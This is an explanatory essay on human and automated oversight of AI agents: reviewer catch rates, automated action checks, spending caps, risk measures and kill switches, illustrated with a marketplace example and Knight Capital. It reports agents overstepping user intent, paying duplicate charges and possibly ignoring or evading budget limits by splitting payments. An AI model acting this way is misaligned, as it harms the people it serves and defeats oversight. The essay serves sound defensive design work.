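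The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed level. This looks like reviewer fatigue, in which people pay less attention with each approval. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers missed about five commands in six when they had barely started. A company that gave its reviewers more breaks might prevent the decline, but it would still have to find out why fresh reviewers miss so much.

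Anthropic makes both the agent and the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, where deleting a database would not have harmed them, and they might have read more carefully on their own machines. All the commands concerned coding. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many mistakes a refund clerk would catch. But the result does show that reviewers can approve most dangerous requests even when the danger is plain in the text, which is enough reason for a company to measure its own catch rate instead of assuming it is high.

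Data from ordinary use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. That may be right, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

A low override rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If 5% of the marketplace's proposed refusals are wrong, a perfect clerk overrules 5% of them, but so does a clerk who picks 5% at random and corrects almost none of the errors. The Dutch authority therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, and its final guidance still includes the measure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

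Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings. Those who approve actions manually may work on riskier projects, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study.

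### Why attentive people miss mistakes

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it conflicts with what one knows or can see. The order of information adds to the effect, because a reviewer who first reads "possible fraudster" tends to interpret everything that follows with that suspicion in mind. The Dutch draft notes that a red risk score can suggest guilt by its colour alone. It also describes the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust a system that is more accurate than they are. A clerk can therefore make decisions worse by overruling the AI too often or too rarely.

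Some inattention is a reasonable response to an AI that is usually right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent on checking against the cost of a missed mistake. Let *k* be the average number of minutes needed to find a mistake that is there, *r* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes that it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

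*q*\* = *k* / (*c* − *r*).

With *k* = 5, *r* = 10 and *c* = 600, this threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate *q* is above it, the best checking time is *k* × ln(*q*/*q*\*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the AI gets 10% of its drafts wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes and will find 92% of the mistakes.

Now suppose the reviewer believes that the AI is wrong only 1% of the time. The same formula gives a checking time of about 50 seconds, in which the reviewer, with the same skill and energy as before, finds 15% of the mistakes. The reviewer also looks more productive, because the time saved is visible immediately and the missed mistakes appear later, often in another department.

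Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When the experimenter understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, instead of none. The experiment did not test people, who may respond less neatly. But on this model, a clerk who must finish 100 cases a day has reason to check less than buyers would want, because checking takes the clerk's time while a wrong refusal harms the buyer. Managers can change this by telling clerks how often the AI is wrong and giving them time to check.

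### How more review can make the outcome less safe

If reviewers tire, each harmless case that the AI escalates uses attention that a harmful one may need later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. For review number *n* beyond the capacity, the chance is

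max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th review, but has a 50% chance at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an AI proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. If it escalates all 100, the reviewer has an average chance of about 56% of catching each dangerous one, so between four and five get through. If an automatic screen instead approves the 50 that look safest, and one of those is dangerous, the reviewer sees only the other 50. The average chance of catching a dangerous action rises to 87%, and the reviewer misses about one of the remaining nine. In total, about two dangerous actions get through, fewer than half as many as when the reviewer checks all 100.

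Cutting the number of reviews improves safety only if the screen still sends enough of the dangerous actions to the reviewer. In this example, it has to send at least seven of the ten. If it approved 50 actions at random, five dangerous ones would get through without any review and the total getting through would rise to almost six, which is worse than escalating everything.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, a sample deliberately weighted towards hard cases. An AI model scored the risk of each action.

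| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the AI escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation, and the safest share is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire. It also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, while the testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% at the start. The exact shares are no guide for a real company, but the reasoning holds wherever reviewers' attention declines and the screen is reasonably good.

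Another difficulty is that a company can't calculate a catch rate until it has decided what counts as a mistake. This is much easier for a payment to the wrong account than for a suspected counterfeit. In Turan's study, an AI model labelled the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labelled 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these roles did.

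### An automated check in place of a person

The automated check did so much better than the testers that managers may wonder whether they need a human reviewer at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. A separate AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it. A quick filter first flags suspicious commands, and the model then reasons more carefully about those to avoid blocking harmless ones.

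On 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A vague request to "clean up", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. In an independent test in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous tasks, the automated check missed far more. The 89% from the study with testers therefore applies to clearly dangerous commands, and managers shouldn't expect it where an instruction's limits are open to interpretation.

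In Anthropic's study, keeping both the person and the check would have stopped very few more dangerous commands than the check alone. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the check missed seem to have been hard for people as well.

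It therefore makes more sense to give people a different task from the automated check than to have them repeat it. Claude Code returns to asking the user when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, because an agent that is blocked repeatedly has probably misunderstood something. The Anthropic engineers write that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Someone who clicks through requests at the rate the testers did isn't providing the careful review that the company recommends.

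The law also limits this substitution, because an automated check does not count as human review, however accurate it is. The marketplace could use one to approve supplier payments, where it mainly risks its own money. If it used one to approve suspensions, the decision would still be solely automated.

### Green's critique and the evidence since

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that requiring oversight can even do harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame from the agency that bought the system to the employee who approved its output. He proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works, and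 that the public should be able to review the case before the system goes into use.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better on average than people alone. But the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was more accurate than the people using it, they tended to overrule it when it was right. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most used systems much weaker than today's.

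Later work supports Green on quick approvals, but not the stronger view that people can't review well. The best counterexample comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A court grants a default judgment to the party that sued when the other side never responds. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt cases, and its attorneys have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. The court should have refused 4% of them because of a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, and should have awarded a lower amount in another 10%.

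The failures in the audit were human and involved no AI, which shows that the alternative to an imperfect system may be an overworked attorney. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and shows the quotation or table in the case file that supports the recommendation. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to the assistant. Each student then had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases.

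With the assistant, the students' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and they needed 25.9% less time per requirement. When the amount requested didn't match the original complaint, they noticed in 17 of 18 reviews, compared with 11 of 18 without the assistant. By following the assistant, they made some errors that unaided students avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, although the study was too small to establish that difference firmly.

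The participants were law students with more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys, so the gain might be different in a real court. Reviewing was the students' whole task, and they worked through an explicit list of requirements. Defects were also fairly common, whereas each of Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among requests that interrupted other work. Worledge and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the citations, which let people verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. Earlier research had found that explanations without such evidence can increase over-reliance. The marketplace's agent could likewise attach the courier's delivery photograph and the buyer's earlier claims to each proposed refusal, instead of a paragraph arguing for refusal.

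### Changes that improve review

One remedy is to let reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs for making people think first, with 199 participants who made decisions about the nutrients in meals. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with showing an explanation alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its review screen by staff satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

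Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's proposal. The marketplace might use this method for all 40 suspensions, where a mistake costs a seller a week's income, but for only ten of the 100 refusals that each clerk handles in a day. It could also compare the clerks' independent judgements with the AI's proposals. The Dutch draft recommends such comparisons to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement, though it reports no measurements of the effect.

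Another remedy is to seed the reviewers' work with deliberate errors. People are bad at finding things they rarely encounter. In laboratory searches for objects in cluttered images, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) reduced the problem with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and observers got immediate feedback. Rare mistakes are also a problem when reading refund claims, although that task differs from checking X-ray-like images.

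If the AI improves until only one proposed refusal in 100 is wrong, a clerk meets about one real mistake a day, and four seeded mistakes would raise that to five in 104 cases. The seeded cases should concern invented buyers, and the system must discard the clerk's decisions on them so that no money moves. Clerks should know that the company does this, and managers should use the results for feedback instead of punishment. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which calls the method mystery shopping, warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly.

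Seeding also measures the catch rate directly, as Anthropic's study did. If ten clerks each receive four seeded errors a day, they receive 200 in total over five days. If they correct 120, their catch rate is 60%, give or take about seven percentage points. Managers need that figure to set limits on the money an AI may commit. The rate applies only to the kinds of error that were seeded, so the marketplace should copy its seeded errors from real mistakes that customers or auditors have found.

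Organisations can also ask people to review fewer, larger items. The evidence for this is indirect: the testers' declining catch rate, Turan's model and the higher rejection rate for plans than for single actions. At the marketplace, 80 proposed refusals in one day might all rest on one courier's claim that it delivered the parcels. A clerk who sees them together can check whether that courier's scanner was working. Ten clerks who each saw eight of them among many other cases might not think to check.

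Approving decisions as a batch doesn't count as human review when they seriously affect people, because the ICO's conditions apply to each person separately. A manager who approves 40 suspensions together hasn't reviewed any seller's case. But 40 cases a day are few enough to review individually. Two clerks with 20 suspensions each would have 24 minutes per seller in an eight-hour day, six times as long as the Los Angeles attorneys have for a debt case.

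## Money limits on what AI may decide alone

A clerk might need about as long to check a €30 refund as an €8,000 supplier payment, so it makes sense to let the AI handle small sums alone and have clerks check large ones. Managers can calculate where to set the limit. But a limit on each decision doesn't prevent many small mistakes from adding up to a large loss, so managers also need limits on totals and a reliable way to enforce them.

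### Two meanings of value at risk

People use "value at risk" for two quantities. One is the amount at stake, the most that a single wrong decision can lose, which is €8,000 for a typical supplier payment at the marketplace. The other is a statistic from finance, usually shortened to VaR, which is the loss that a set of decisions will not exceed over a period, with a stated probability. If the marketplace's refunds have a daily 95% VaR of €13,000, mistaken refunds should cost €13,000 or less on 95 days out of 100.

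A policy that lets the AI act alone "where the value at risk is below €10,000" could therefore be read as a limit on each decision, which would allow any number of €8,000 payments. It could also be read as requiring the total losses from all the AI's decisions to stay below €10,000 on most days.

### When it pays to check a single decision

Each decision has an amount *V* at stake. The AI gets a share *p* of decisions wrong. The reviewer has a catch rate of *r* and wrongly overturns a share *f* of correct decisions, and each review costs *c*. We assume that either kind of mistake loses the full amount.

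Without review, the average loss per decision is *pV*. With review, the company pays *c*, still loses *V* on each mistake that the reviewer misses, and also loses *V* whenever the reviewer overturns a correct decision. The average cost is then

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*V* + (1 − *p*)*fV*.

Review pays when this is less than *pV*, which is the case when *V* is above

*V*\* = *c* / (*pr* − (1 − *p*)*f*).

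Suppose a clerk costs the marketplace €400 a day and reviews 100 cases a day, or €4 per review, and the AI gets 2% of its decisions wrong. The break-even limit then depends on how accurate the clerk is.

| Catch rate (*r*) | Correct decisions overturned (*f*) | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | €333 |
| 60% | 0.5% | €563 |
| 13.6% | None | €1,471 |
| 13.6% | 0.5% | Never |

Testers in Anthropic's study caught dangerous commands at the lower of the two rates. Refund clerks may do better, but the limit more than quadruples between the two rates, so a company that hasn't measured its catch rate can't set the limit with much confidence.

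In the last row, review does more harm than good whatever amount of money is at stake. Out of 10,000 decisions, the AI gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 27 of these but also overturns 49 of the 9,800 correct decisions. When an AI is right 98% of the time, review can do more good than harm only if the reviewer overturns wrong decisions at more than 49 times the rate at which they overturn correct ones.

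That result relies on the assumption that overturning a correct decision loses the full amount. This is reasonable for a refund, because a buyer who is wrongly refused €30 is €30 poorer. It's too pessimistic for a supplier payment, which the company can still make once the supplier complains. If a wrongly blocked payment costs only 5% of its amount in late fees and staff time, the limit in the last row becomes €1,616.

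If reviewers caught 60% of wrong decisions and overturned no correct ones, reviewing all 20,000 refunds would cost €80,000 a day and prevent €7,200 of losses. Reviewing all 200 supplier payments would cost €800 a day and prevent €19,200. Payments may take longer to check than refunds, but even at €40 per review, checking them all would cost €8,000 a day, less than the losses prevented.

The company can also review just the larger refunds. Suppose 200 refunds a day exceed €333 and average €500. Reviewing only those would cost €800 and prevent €1,200 of losses. The formula can't set the rule for seller suspensions in the same way, because much of the harm to a seller doesn't cost the company money.

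A more accurate AI raises the limit. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, reviewers find half as many mistakes per review and *V*\* doubles to €667. But error rates differ greatly between AI models. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models the same 80 tasks, in which an agent had to buy data within a budget from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The agents failed 175 of the 960 runs. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks, while another, GPT-6 Luna, passed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers.

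These failure rates don't apply to ordinary invoices, because the researchers set traps and the budgets were tiny. The researchers' company also operates the service they used to run the models. Still, the results show how uncertain an error rate can be, even for a good model. One failure in 80 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, and at that rate, with the same clerk as in the table's first row, the break-even limit would be €95.

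### How a mistake becomes a loss

Human review isn't the only way to reduce losses. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide the average loss from a decision into three factors:

*E*[Loss] = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

*P*(*F*) is the probability that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*. *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of the harm. For a supplier payment that the AI makes alone, the average loss is 2% × 100% × €8,000, or €160. If a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, 40% of failures lead to harm and the average loss falls to €64. Review therefore prevents an average loss of €96 per payment, or €19,200 a day across 200 payments.

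Because the factors multiply, halving any of them halves the average loss. The marketplace could reduce failures by using a better model, limit their spread by holding each payment for a few hours so that staff have time to cancel it, and reduce their severity by insuring itself against fraud. Srivastava and Sah show that a fixed budget reduces the average loss most when the last euro spent on preventing failures reduces it by as much as the last euro spent on containing them. They also argue that organisations now spend too much on the model and too little on what happens after it fails, but they offer no data on actual spending.

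In a worked example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each resulting harm costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures spread and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15% spread and it loses $225,000. The extra review costs $100,000, so it appears to be an excellent investment.

The saving depends almost entirely on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the monthly loss would be $1,296,000. That is slightly more than under automation, where the example assumes that the lender still stops 15% of failures, so the lender would have spent $100,000 without reducing its losses.

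The decomposition also assumes that harm occurs only when the system fails, so it leaves out the harm done when reviewers overturn correct decisions. And it assumes that more automation doesn't change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be wrong, for instance if a company tests a highly automated system more carefully. They leave measuring all three factors to later work.

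### Why a limit on each decision is not enough

An average loss can hide a rare but very large one. Suppose two refund agents each get 2% of their decisions wrong on average. The first makes its mistakes at random, about 400 a day at €30 each, for an average daily loss of €12,000. Its daily total stays between about €10,800 and €13,200 on 95 days out of 100. The second makes no mistakes on most days, but on one day in 50 a fault makes every refund wrong and the company loses €600,000. Both agents cost the company an average of €12,000 a day, and the break-even formula gives the same limit for both.

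A limit of €50 per refund does little to restrict how much the second agent can pay out in total. If a shared fault raised all 20,000 refunds to the limit, the marketplace would have €1 million at stake in one day, and none of the refunds would need approval.

When one model handles every case, a single fault, such as a misread courier code, can affect them all. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, sellers sometimes asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Across the 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. With only one run per task, the study can't measure how consistent each model is, but nine errors out of nine don't look random.

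In one of these cases, the second charge was a tenth of a cent and well within the budget, so no limit on single payments would have stopped it. The payment system could have stopped it by comparing the charge with earlier receipts, one of the checks the researchers recommend.

Splitting a payment into smaller ones can also get around the limit. If the AI may pay up to €333 alone, a fraudster can turn a false invoice for €8,000 into 25 invoices for €320, and no reviewer will see any of them. An agent might also split a genuine invoice if it is told to get the supplier paid and only small payments go through. The limit should therefore apply to the total that one supplier receives over a week or a month, as well as to each payment.

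### What VaR misses

VaR describes a whole set of decisions instead of a single one, but it can miss rare, large losses. The daily 95% VaR is about €13,000 for the agent with random mistakes. It is zero for the agent that fails completely on one day in 50, because that agent loses nothing on 98% of days. A manager who compared the two figures would choose the second agent, even though it can lose €600,000 in a day.

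In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (2001), Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori trace this problem to a common misunderstanding. People often describe a 95% VaR as the most that an investor can lose in the worst 5% of cases, when it is the least. VaR does not reflect how much worse those cases can get, so an investment that earns a little almost every day and very rarely loses a fortune can seem to carry no risk. An AI that saves wages every day and seldom fails has the same pattern.

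A company can also underestimate the combined risk of several agents if it adds up their VaRs. Suppose the refund agent and the payment agent each have a 4% chance of losing €100,000 in a month, independently of each other. Each has a 96% chance of losing nothing, so each has a 95% VaR of zero. But the chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which is below 95%, so the 95% VaR of the two together is €100,000.

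Two departments could each report no risk, and the company would still have a substantial one. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sound measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two things together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks:

*ρ*(*X* + *Y*) ≤ *ρ*(*X*) + *ρ*(*Y*).

VaR fails this test in the example because the agents' combined VaR of €100,000 is more than the sum of their separate VaRs, which are both zero. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, always passes it, and Acerbi and colleagues give a short proof. For one agent, the worst 5% of months consist of the 4% in which it loses €100,000 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is €80,000. For the two agents together, the worst 5% include the 0.16% in which both fail,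 and the average loss is €103,200.

| | 95% VaR | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | €0 | €80,000 |
| Payment agent | €0 | €80,000 |
| Both together | €100,000 | €103,200 |

The exact definition matters when losses come in jumps, as they do here. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* warns that averaging the losses beyond VaR can break subadditivity again. If an analyst averaged every outcome at or above the VaR, each agent would appear to risk €4,000 and the two together about €102,000. The correct method averages exactly the worst 5% of outcomes, even if that means including only part of a group of equal outcomes.

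Some economists think the case against VaR is overstated. *Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. In a later version, Daníelsson and co-authors add that VaR needs less data and is easier to check against actual results. Their argument is strongest where losses vary smoothly, as market prices usually do, and weaker for AI agents, because a software fault tends to affect either no cases or a great many.

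If the marketplace ran the second refund agent for 30 days, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no fault, in which case VaR and expected shortfall calculated from those days would both be zero. A company with a new agent therefore has to imagine a bad day before one appears in its records.

Banking regulators have taken a similar approach. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international banking standards, requires banks that use their own models for market risk to calculate expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, every day for the whole bank and for each trading desk. They must base the calculation on a period of severe stress. If a bank can't model a particular risk and can't offer its supervisor an acceptable stress scenario, it must assume the maximum possible loss. Not every jurisdiction applies these standards yet. According to Regulation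 Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026), the EU adopted temporary relief in June because it expected other major jurisdictions to delay.

The maximum-loss rule is the most useful one for the marketplace, which has no history of major AI faults to use in estimating how likely one is. Its managers can instead decide how much they are willing to lose to one fault, and cap the AI's total spending so that it can't lose more.

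### Caps on totals

Stockbrokers had to deal with fast, repeated errors long before AI agents existed. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

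The rule requires automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange. These checks must limit the total exposure of each customer and of the broker. They must also block orders that have an abnormal size or price or appear to be duplicates. The broker itself must control the checks, with few exceptions, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

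The marketplace could use the same structure. It refunds €25,000 in an average hour. If the busiest hour normally reaches €35,000, a cap of €40,000 an hour would not block normal refunds. A single cap on all refunds would still fail to catch a fault that affects only a small share of the total, so the company needs narrower caps too. The SEC's rule similarly calls for brokers to set limits by sector or security where appropriate.

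| Fault | Limit | Loss before the limit stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A loop issues 100 refunds a second at €50 each | €40,000 an hour for all refunds | At most €40,000, within eight seconds |
| The AI reads "delivered" as "lost" for one courier's 5,000 parcels, worth €30 each | €6,000 a day in refunds for that courier | At most €6,000, instead of €150,000 |
| A fraudster splits an €8,000 invoice into 25 payments of €320 | Review once a supplier's payments exceed €333 in a week | €320, if the reviewer spots the fraud |
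| The AI gets a random 2% of refunds wrong | None of these | €12,000 a day, with no end |

The last row shows why caps can't replace other checks. Scattered mistakes don't push any total above its normal level, so the company will find them only through complaints or sample audits.

A cap's effect also depends on how the system counts spending. If the hourly total resets on the hour, a fault that starts at 10:59 can spend €40,000 before 11:00 and another €40,000 just after. A rolling total, which covers the last 60 minutes, prevents this. Commitments that the bank hasn't yet paid should count as well. If ten copies of the refund agent read a shared total of €36,000 for the past hour, and each approves another €4,000 at the same moment, together they will have spent €76,000. For the same reason, the SEC measures a broker's exposure by the orders it enters, whether or not they lead to a trade.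 *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include money the agent has reserved but not yet spent.

If agents can't share one running total, the company can divide the cap among them. In the SEC's example, a broker gives a customer an overall limit of $1 million across five exchanges by allowing $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer hasn't used the limit at another. If the marketplace ran separate systems in five countries, it could allow each one €8,000 in refunds an hour. This would keep total refunds within the overall cap, but it could stop refunds in Germany on a busy afternoon while the other four countries were still below their limits.

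Every cap will sometimes block legitimate payments. In tests of agents that paid for access to online services, *APEX* (2026) found that spending limits reduced total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the system blocked those that would exceed the budget. The saving does not show that the limits prevented bad purchases, because a budget that blocks good and bad purchases alike also reduces spending.

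The marketplace should therefore send a blocked refund to a clerk instead of refusing it. A warning before the cap is reached gives staff time to find out whether the cause is a fault or a busy day. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes controls on a company's spending on AI models, gives the example of an email at 90% of the allowance and a block at 100%.

If the cause is a busy day, a manager may need to raise the cap. Temporary increases are a weak point in any system of limits because they can easily become permanent. The *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists cases where firms did not require approval for changes made during the day, record the reasons or make sure that temporary limits returned to their earlier values. Another failure it lists is relying on several separate controls without considering their combined effect.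 The marketplace could let a manager raise the hourly cap for one afternoon, with a written reason, and have the system restore the €40,000 cap at midnight.

### Limits outside the AI

A company can write "never spend more than €40,000 an hour" into the AI's instructions or build the limit into its payment system. Singapore's technology regulator prefers technical access controls to instructions, and the same reasoning applies to spending limits. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a budget in the instructions as a best-effort measure, since an agent may ignore or exceed it. A hard limit is applied outside the model, between its actions, and stops the agent even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

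A hard limit is easier to enforce exactly on payments than on the cost of running the AI. The amount of a payment is known before any money moves, but the full cost of a request is known only after the model has answered.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies the principle to everything an AI does in a company's systems. The AI may propose an action, but a separate enforcement point carries it out only with valid authorisation. The book presents this as a design and reports no measurements. It also does not give the amounts at which a person should step in, so a company that adopts the design still has to calculate its own limits.

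The payment system can check more than the amount. Under *AESP*, it works through a fixed list of checks, including the size of the payment, the time of day, whether the recipient is on an approved list and whether this is the first payment to that recipient. It then compares the agent's totals with the budget. A review of first payments would also cover changed bank details if the system treats a new account as a new recipient.

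*AESP* also requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent wider permissions. Tightening a limit is less dangerous, so the marketplace could let its software do that automatically, for example by halving a courier's cap after repeated complaints.

A spending limit also works only if it is switched on. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, spending rules are active by default, because if an employee forgets to enable a cap, nobody notices until the money has been spent. The marketplace could test its caps each month by submitting a test refund that exceeds one of them and checking that the system blocks it.

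### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had a limit low enough to have prevented a disaster, but it was not connected to anything. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

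The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated this function. The function had originally used a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders activated the old function, and the server kept sending new orders to the exchanges long after it had bought or sold enough shares to fill them.

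In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades and acquired unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. It lost over $460 million. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so no employee could have enforced the limit by hand.

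Knight relied on monitoring instead. Senior staff saw large positions building up, but their screen showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

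The staff had no procedure for shutting down the router, so they looked for the cause while it continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year by then. The company's review of its controls had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

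Srivastava and Sah estimate that stronger oversight, including a switch that could stop trading within five minutes, would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. They reach this figure by assuming a maximum loss of $500 million and a 15% chance that a failure would spread. They also calculate a 98% probability of failure by working backwards from the actual loss, which they put at $440 million, but a single accident can't establish such a probability. The SEC's account supports the simpler conclusion that an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within seconds, while people needed 45 minutes.

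A stop switch is still necessary for faults that no cap detects. The marketplace could let any clerk on duty stop the refund agent without asking permission, but require a manager's approval to restart it. Stopping for an hour would delay about 830 refunds, which would do little harm compared with an uncontrolled fault. The switch should cut off the agent's access to the payment system, because an instruction to stop would have to pass through the software that may have failed. Staff should use the switch before they look for the cause.

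## The evidence needed before human review is removed

If the marketplace's clerks review every refund today, its managers need a way to tell when the clerks can stop. A few weeks without complaints are weak evidence, because buyers seldom complain about a refund they shouldn't have received. The managers have to choose an acceptable error rate in advance, then check enough of the AI's decisions to show that it stays below that rate.

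### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that *n* decisions contain no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 cases without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 error-free cases. With one mistake it needs about 4,700 cases, and with two about 6,300.

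The company also has to know that the cases it counts as correct contain no errors. If clerks notice only 60% of the AI's mistakes, 3,000 refunds without a correction may still contain errors, and the company needs 5,000 to reach the same bound. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would need about 22,000. Having experienced staff examine a smaller sample thoroughly is usually cheaper than counting ordinary approvals.

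The acceptable error rate depends on the money at stake. By the break-even formula, a €4 check that catches 60% of mistakes stops being worthwhile for an €8,000 payment once the AI gets fewer than 1 in 1,200 wrong. To show that the error rate is that low, the company needs 18 days' worth of payments, or 3,600, all of which it knows to be correct.

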